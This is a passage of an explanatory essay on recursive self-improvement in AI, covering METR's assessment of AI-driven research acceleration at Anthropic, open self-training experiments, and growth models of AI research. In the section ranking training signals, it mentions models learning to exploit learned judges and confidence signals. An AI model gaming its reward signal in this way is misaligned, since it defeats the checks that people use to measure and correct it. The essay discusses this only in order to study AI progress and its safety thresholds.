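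By Chen and colleagues' definition, this is still bounded improvement, because the human decisions and test results used to select the reviewers never change. Those decisions keep the reviewers from drifting but check the writers only indirectly. The papers' acceptance rates come from AI judges, so they do not show whether human scientists would find the papers any better.

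## AI used to develop AI, at Anthropic and in open experiments

Agents that rewrite their own harness work inside a search that people designed, on tasks with a score. AI companies use their models in less structured ways, to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. Better models could speed up work on their successors without any program rewriting itself. Most claims about this speedup come from the companies. The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by the nonprofit METR.

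### What METR examined

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores (including unreleased models' scores), training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. Anthropic didn't pay for the assessment but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

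METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and progress depends heavily on compute, so speeding it up would probably take a big increase in some other input.

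### How much faster the models are improving

The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is a poor guide to a long trend, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The index deals with this through item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common form of the method, a model with ability $C_m$ has an expected score on benchmark $b$ of

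$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with ability. If $\alpha_b$ is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points above that scores 73%, and one 20 points above scores 88%. Equal steps in ability bring smaller and smaller gains on that benchmark, so harder benchmarks have to carry the measurement on.

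According to hugobowne's page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal and public data, so the two indexes are not directly comparable.

METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the index would rise about as much in one year as it previously did in two. The table compares this figure with the alternatives.

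| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its range extends beyond the confidence interval at both ends, which is sensible because the interval reflects only the uncertainty within one analysis. The lowest estimate from the other analyses shows hardly any acceleration.

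Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores could be the misleading ones.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from new models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, allows that Mythos Preview might be an outlier. The internal models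 make the single-jump explanation less plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

The index could mislead in either direction. It concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other tasks. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration. But the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. The ratio of 1.9 also depends on the statistical model's assumption that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. A different scale could give a different ratio from the same answers.

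### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Growth in training compute could be an alternative explanation for the acceleration only if that growth had itself sped up, and METR is confident that this was not the cause. Anthropic trains its newer models with more compute, but training compute was also growing before October 2025. For example, if compute tripled every year throughout and each tripling added eight points to the index, it would account for eight points a year both before and after the change, but not for the faster rise.

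That finding concerns the compute used for training. Anthropic also needs compute to run experiments and AI agents, and a company with less compute might not have been able to use AI so heavily. Compute may therefore have helped make the acceleration possible, even if faster growth in training runs did not cause it.

Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also speed up progress. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the assessment found that such causes may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

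The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, not its share of the research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On this reading, progress without AI would still be about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI would multiply the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

Progress has accelerated sharply before, apparently for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. A change in how companies train models may therefore be able to nearly double the rate of progress without AI doing much of the research. The timing of the new acceleration is not enough to tell these causes apart, so attributing it to AI depends on METR's other evidence, most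 of which is not public.

### Why reports of 12-fold productivity are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the index suggests. In informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express, people using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain.

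According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company. For example, suppose a project needs six days of a researcher's work and six days of waiting for training runs. If the researcher becomes 12 times as fast, the work takes half a day and the project takes six and a half days instead of twelve. The researcher could truthfully report a 12-fold speedup, but the project would be only 1.85 times as fast.

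METR (2026) had raised related doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey to argue about the risks of automated research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Featured Research* also describes a survey of 349 technical workers about AI tools in early 2026. The median respondent reported that the tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, and METR doubts that even this gain is so large. Those workers did not have Anthropic's newest models, so the surveys are not directly comparable.

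Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a precise meaning for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. If the claim were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI, but with technical staff who each worked four times as fast, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely, and says that if he believed in it, he would expect much more powerful AI to arrive far sooner.

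Code output is a more objective measure, though a flawed one. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implies a large gain. He calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

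A simple model shows how such an inference can work, and why the assumption about quality matters. Let research output $Y$ depend on code $C$ and all other work $R$:

$$Y = C^{s} R^{1-s}.$$

If $s$ is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because $8^{1/3} = 2$. If each line is worth half as much as before, the gain falls to $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

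METR describes the interviews and surveys as consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. This is a modest claim, because twelvefold personal gains could fit a company that is twice as fast, as in the project above, but also one that is 1.3 or three times as fast.

### Assistance and the research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. METR saw some signs that autonomous work will matter more soon. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is what Hyperdimensional calls weak recursion, in which AI is a major input to a process that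 people still run.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries the work forward under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on how well Claude can judge its own role.

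The index measures who leads the work, while METR's estimate measures how fast the resulting models improve, so one can change without the other. If Claude led 26% of the work and finished it instantly, and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would take 74% of the original time, which is about 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.9 times as fast, AI would also have to speed up the other 74% by a factor of about 1.4, through assistance that the index does not count as leading.

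Claude could also lead most projects without progress accelerating much, if the remaining human decisions or the wait for compute slowed the work. The share of projects it leads cannot exceed 100%, while the rate of progress has no such limit. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was, which is doubtful because companies presumably hand over the easiest work first.

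### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the findings did depend on the redacted material.

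Readers can see the estimated trend but cannot rerun Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Rodriguez notes that they also cannot follow most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. They therefore cannot judge whether 50% or 95% would fit the evidence equally well. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. As a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

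The same problem affects METR's conclusion about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that even faster acceleration is a significant risk, although whether acceleration can sustain itself also depends on how quickly returns diminish. METR has little confidence in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, because other researchers could have used it to look for one that METR missed.

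In its published conclusions, METR attributes the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but doesn't name any training method as the cause. The conclusions are therefore not evidence that self-distillation, self-play or training on a model's own judgements produced the acceleration. Such methods may have contributed, or Anthropic may have gained more from ordinary programming help. McCandlish said the company had deliberately withheld exactly what is driving the speed-up.

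### Anthropic's threshold and its response

Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above two matters because, as Rodriguez explains, Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where its AI doubles the pace of its research progress. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but not yet a twofold one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in a private version, which METR also read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would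 have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

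Part of this disagreement may be about what the threshold measures. METR's central estimate nearly reaches it if the whole acceleration counts, but is a factor of about 1.6, as calculated above, if only AI's contribution counts. The uncertainty range includes two in either case, so a company that wanted its precautions in place before the threshold was reached would have good reason to act on a figure of 1.6.

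McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to state exactly. He defended the redactions, saying the information is commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to its safety policy.

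The second argument has some merit, because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help competitors, including less careful ones. But the argument is a better reason to withhold methods than to withhold every measurement, though the two may be hard to separate. Brinsa objects that the public was given the conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would let a second group check the reasoning without making it public.

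KSL notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the report appeared. Investors might like rapid progress but worry about a crossed safety threshold, so it is hard to say which way the planned sale would bias the company's account of itself.

### Open experiments

Published experiments are much smaller, but other researchers can examine what the agents did. In A-Evolve-Training, an agent ran four rounds of training on a model with 30 billion parameters. This resembles part of the work of an AI company's staff, who decide what to change between training runs. But the four rounds would be recursive self-improvement only if each improved model made the agent better at running the next round.

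In July 2026, Kirgis and co-authors tested a less routine part of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not recall the answers from their training data. The agents did all the engineering and produced a paper on each question, but the original authors rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

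Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. The agents also used older models than those behind Anthropic's latest figures. Even so, the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. An agent that can do all the engineering on a project may save a researcher weeks, even when the paper it writes on its own is not good enough to accept.

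## What the cases have in common and whether their gains compound

The nine cases range from single training methods to the work of a whole company. The last column of the table shows whether the system became better at producing improvements, not just at its tasks.

| Case | What changes | What judges the change | What comes from outside | Rounds reported | Better at improving itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
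| SDFT | Weights | A copy that sees a demonstration | Demonstrations | One run per skill, three skills in a row | Not tested |
| SDPO and OPSD | Weights | A copy that sees feedback or a worked solution | Tests, worked solutions | One run | Partly: in a follow-up, renewing the teacher helped for 100 updates |
| SSD | Weights | Nothing | Programming problems | 1 | Not tested |
| SEAL | Weights | Test score of a copy trained on the self-edit | Passages, questions with answers | 2 | Yes, but the gains shrank quickly |
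| Absolute Zero and R-Zero | Weights | Python interpreter; majority vote | Interpreter; nothing beyond the base model | One run; up to 4 | Somewhat: trained proposers set more useful problems |
| TTRL and Intuitor | Weights | Majority vote; confidence | Questions without answers | One run | Unclear: experiments disagree on the value of fresh labels |
| Rubric rewards | Weights | A judge with a rubric | Reference answers, the judge | One run | No: the judge stays fixed |
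| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | Benchmark score | Tasks, tests, a frozen model | 80 | Probably, but at a higher cost |
| AI development at Anthropic | Successive models | Benchmarks and staff | People, compute, data | No fixed rounds | Probably, by an uncertain amount |

In the first eight cases, people designed the improvement procedure and mostly did not change it afterwards. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in research agents, which make training and other AI software more efficient while the research process itself gets no more efficient.

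Every system also depends on something it did not produce, even if that is only a base model trained on human text. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes two numbers for any self-improvement result, one for how much the system amplified abilities it already had and one for how much it imported from outside. SDFT imports an expert answer to every question, while TTRL imports only the questions and mostly amplifies what the model could already do. Chen, Wang and Qu cite a theoretical argument that self-training degenerates if the share of outside information falls towards zero, but they add that nobody has established the minimum share needed to prevent this.

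Evidence for the last column is scarce across the field. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to select it, but only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the whole process, without which a good result may come from one lucky search.

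Twenty-six of the studies claim a better improvement procedure, but only four compare an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on the same budget, a comparison that Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is weaker evidence because it compares two whole searches rather than two editors working on the same agent. The experiment on self-made video games came closer to a swap test, since the same number of training games produced a larger gain when they came from a later model.

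*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that no study has demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Do gains follow the reliability of the signal?

Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that guide self-improvement, from most to least reliable:

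1. **Formal verifiers**, such as proof checkers, never accept an invalid proof.
2. **Execution feedback**, such as a test suite, is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. **Learned judges** are limited by their own competence, and a model can learn to exploit them.
4. **Intrinsic signals**, such as a model's confidence or its agreement with itself, are the cheapest and the easiest to exploit.

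The less reliable signals cover more tasks. A model's confidence, for example, is available for any answer, including medical advice, which a proof checker cannot grade. According to the survey, systems with more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement, but this is a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law".

In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. With no outside check, the amount of change in each revision fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round made the revisions larger again.

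None of the nine cases uses formal proof, so they cannot test its place at the top of the ranking, but several fit the rest. R-Zero's majority votes became less accurate as its problems got harder, which cannot happen to answers that a Python interpreter computes. Models trained with a weak rubric judge peaked and then declined, while those trained with a strong judge held most of their gains. A strict check on video games supported three rounds of improvement, while a lenient check eliminated the gain from the first round.

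SSD fits the common pattern least well, because it improved programming accuracy with no signal about which answers were right. However, the SSD experiments covered only one round, and repeating a similar method reduced the variety of correct programs.

The fairest comparison keeps the model and the training questions the same and changes only the training signal. The Intuitor paper does this with three signals. On school-level maths, correct answers worked best and confidence worst, as the ranking predicts, but the differences were small. On LiveCodeBench, which the training did not cover, confidence did much better than the other two.

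The ranking therefore seems to predict how long gains last better than how large they are at first. Even a reliable signal protects only the skills it measures. A model trained with SDPO learned from checked answers but still lost earlier skills over a sequence of four tasks, because the signal did not test them.

Ranking by reliability alone also ignores the difference between random errors and systematic ones, which do more damage. Subject matter may also explain part of the pattern across the literature, because tests and proof checkers exist mainly for programming and mathematics, where models might improve faster for other reasons.

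### Judging research directions and choosing them

Research on AI needs a signal for which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic has described choosing a direction as the part of research where people are still needed. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that this choice involves two different abilities.

Judging a direction means deciding whether a proposal is sound and deserves resources. This resembles verification, and researchers can measure it. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference, with reviewers' soundness ratings. Twelve leading models consistently overrated the proposals, so they are not yet reliable enough to screen research on their own.

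A laboratory has to choose which research directions to consider before it can judge proposals within them. Suppose it has spent a year raising its model's scores on maths contests. A good judge could identify which of ten proposals would raise those scores further, but comparing the proposals would not reveal that contest scores no longer matter much and that the laboratory should study something else. A better verifier doesn't solve this problem, because it checks answers to a question that someone has already chosen.

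A-Evolve-Training, the agent that trained another model, illustrates the difference. Partway through the run, its internal test scores reached record highs while results on the outside target did not change. The agent detected this and began to treat high internal scores as a warning. It corrected its measure of success but did not change the goal or the range of options, which people had set.

The two abilities are less separate in practice than the survey suggests. A model could generate a thousand research questions and keep those that a judge rates most important. But the judge would need a standard of importance, and soundness can't serve as that standard because a sound study may not be worth doing.

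### When gains compound

Whether a process runs out or keeps going depends on how each gain compares with the last. If a system gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the one before, the total can never exceed

$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.5} = 20.$$

The table starts from the same first gain and changes only the pattern that follows.

| Pattern of gains | Total after 10 rounds | Upper limit |
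|---|---|---|
| Each is half the last | 19.98 | 20 |
| Each is 90% of the last | 65.1 | 100 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the round number) | 29.3 | None |
| Each is the same | 100 | None |
| Each is 10% larger than the last | 159.4 | None |

Gains can shrink every round and still add up without limit, as in the third row, where the total takes 100 rounds to reach 52 points. Only the last row compounds in the strict sense, because each gain makes the next one larger.

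With its best instruction, SEAL gained 5.9 points in the first round and 0.3 in the second. If every later gain shrank in the same proportion, the total would level off at about 6.2 points, but two rounds are too few to establish a pattern. Percentage scores are also a poor measure of compounding because they cannot pass 100%, so any system's gains must eventually shrink.

Progress also depends on how long each round takes. If every round adds 10 points, the first takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. If rounds get longer because experiments get bigger, the same gain per round means slower progress per year.

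### A growth model of AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace rounds with continuous growth. Their model has four main variables:

- **Algorithmic efficiency, $A$**, rises when developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. If a new method halves the computation, $A$ doubles.
- **The rate of improvement, $\dot{A}$**, is how fast algorithmic efficiency rises.
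- **Capabilities, $C$**, depend on algorithmic efficiency and on the compute used for training.
- **Research effort, $R$**, combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and compute for experiments.

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to the research effort that produces better algorithms. Good ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against this loop. The paper defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the supply of compute stay the same. This is weaker than an intelligence explosion, which it defines as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time.

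The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. For example, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage rise in research effort when capabilities rise by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1 - \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The fraction is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and define $C$ as the exponential of the score. They estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 index points.

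The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. This means one extra index point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

Tracing one improvement around the loop explains the threshold. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. With a return to research of 1, keeping up the same growth rate now takes 1% more research effort. The improvement also adds 0.065 index points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, better AI supplies the extra 1%. If each point raises it by 9%, better AI supplies only about 0.6%, and growth slows unless the company adds people or compute.

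The paper roughly estimates the real value at 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but was probably strengthening. An average over 16 points would partly hide that change.

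The threshold itself is also uncertain. The paper cites several estimates of algorithmic progress, and its formula gives quite different answers for them.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 4-fold (hypothetical) | 19% |

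With the highest published estimate, tenfold growth, the threshold falls below 9%, and the paper's conclusion would reverse. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, because it means each unit of effort achieved less. This could matter now, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### What METR's findings change

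METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives new values for the gain from AI, but they differ. The Indian Express describes staff polls showing a 12-fold gain, which over 16 index points would almost exactly meet the 15% threshold. But the model behind those answers is newer than Opus 4.8 and presumably stronger. If it scores 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain is about 13% per point, below the threshold. The polls are also weak evidence.

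Code output suggests a lower figure. Kwa uses it to infer at least a doubling, and a doubling over 16 points is about 4% per point.

METR's measured acceleration is harder to compare with the threshold. If AI has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.6, that gain would meet the threshold only if it came from a rise of about three index points. Anthropic's models have probably gained more than that since October 2025. However, research effort may have grown more than the pace of progress, because doubling the effort need not double the pace.

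The findings therefore raise the plausible range for the feedback without placing it clearly above the threshold. A doubled pace does not show whether the feedback exceeds the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a quantity like the reproduction number of a disease to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. In its model, progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and it can begin to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible.

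Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute from 100% to 55%, which makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". They expect such spurts because AI helps most with work that is easy to check.

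Companies hold most of the data needed to determine these numbers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, and how much of the research budget goes to compute rather than staff. These figures would help estimate research effort without relying on how productive people feel.

### The five-level scale

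*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by Duan and co-authors, instead classifies systems by how much of their own improvement they control. The preprint's five levels run from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself, according to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026). In Live Science's account, *Could AI ever build itself?*, people largely lead development at the lower levels. Higher up, systems increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and eventually they make "meta-improvements" to the way they improve.

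The scale measures autonomy, which says little about results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a separate scale for evidence, with four levels:

- **L0:** The system adapts within one task.
- **L1:** It keeps a new ability for later tasks.
- **L2:** It passes on a changed improvement process.
- **L3:** A test confirms that the changed process produces better improvements.

A system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. A-Evolve-Training ran without people for several weeks, but its four rounds did not test whether it became better at training models. SEAL leaves nearly every decision to people, yet its experiments directly measured whether later self-edits taught the model more. Anthropic's staff still lead most of the research, even though its models may be improving twice as fast as before.

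Kayla Blomquist, a researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

### Hardware, experiments and real-world tests

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He argues that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

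Bentley's hardware requirement is too strict as a definition. In the growth model, acceleration can sustain itself with a fixed supply of chips if software improves fast enough. AI also already contributes to hardware. Google's AlphaEvolve found faster matrix multiplication code, better data-centre schedules and simpler circuits for AI chips. Bentley's point is stronger as a limit on how far software gains can go, because better schedules and simpler circuits don't build chip factories.

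Experiments may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI provides ten times as much research labour but the company has no more compute for experiments, the benefit depends on how well labour can replace compute. If each idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, the extra labour adds nothing. If labour and compute contribute equally and can partly replace each other, output might rise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

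Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure whether labour can replace compute. In one version of their analysis it could, which would allow acceleration through software alone, but in a version that accounted for the growing size of leading experiments it could not. METR tentatively found no compute bottleneck at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much they would gain from doubling each.

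More compute also costs money. Duan and co-authors acknowledge that self-improvement is pointless if developing and testing the next model costs more than the benefits it brings. In the growth model, better AI can earn more revenue, which can pay for more chips. But that feedback loop is slower than one through software, and it depends on outside conditions such as local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

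Bentley's demand for real-world testing applies to some abilities more than others. A model that speeds up training code can measure the result within hours, so AI research could accelerate on such tasks without much contact with the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. For physical tasks, the tests can mislead. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics study in which new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task the skills were meant for.
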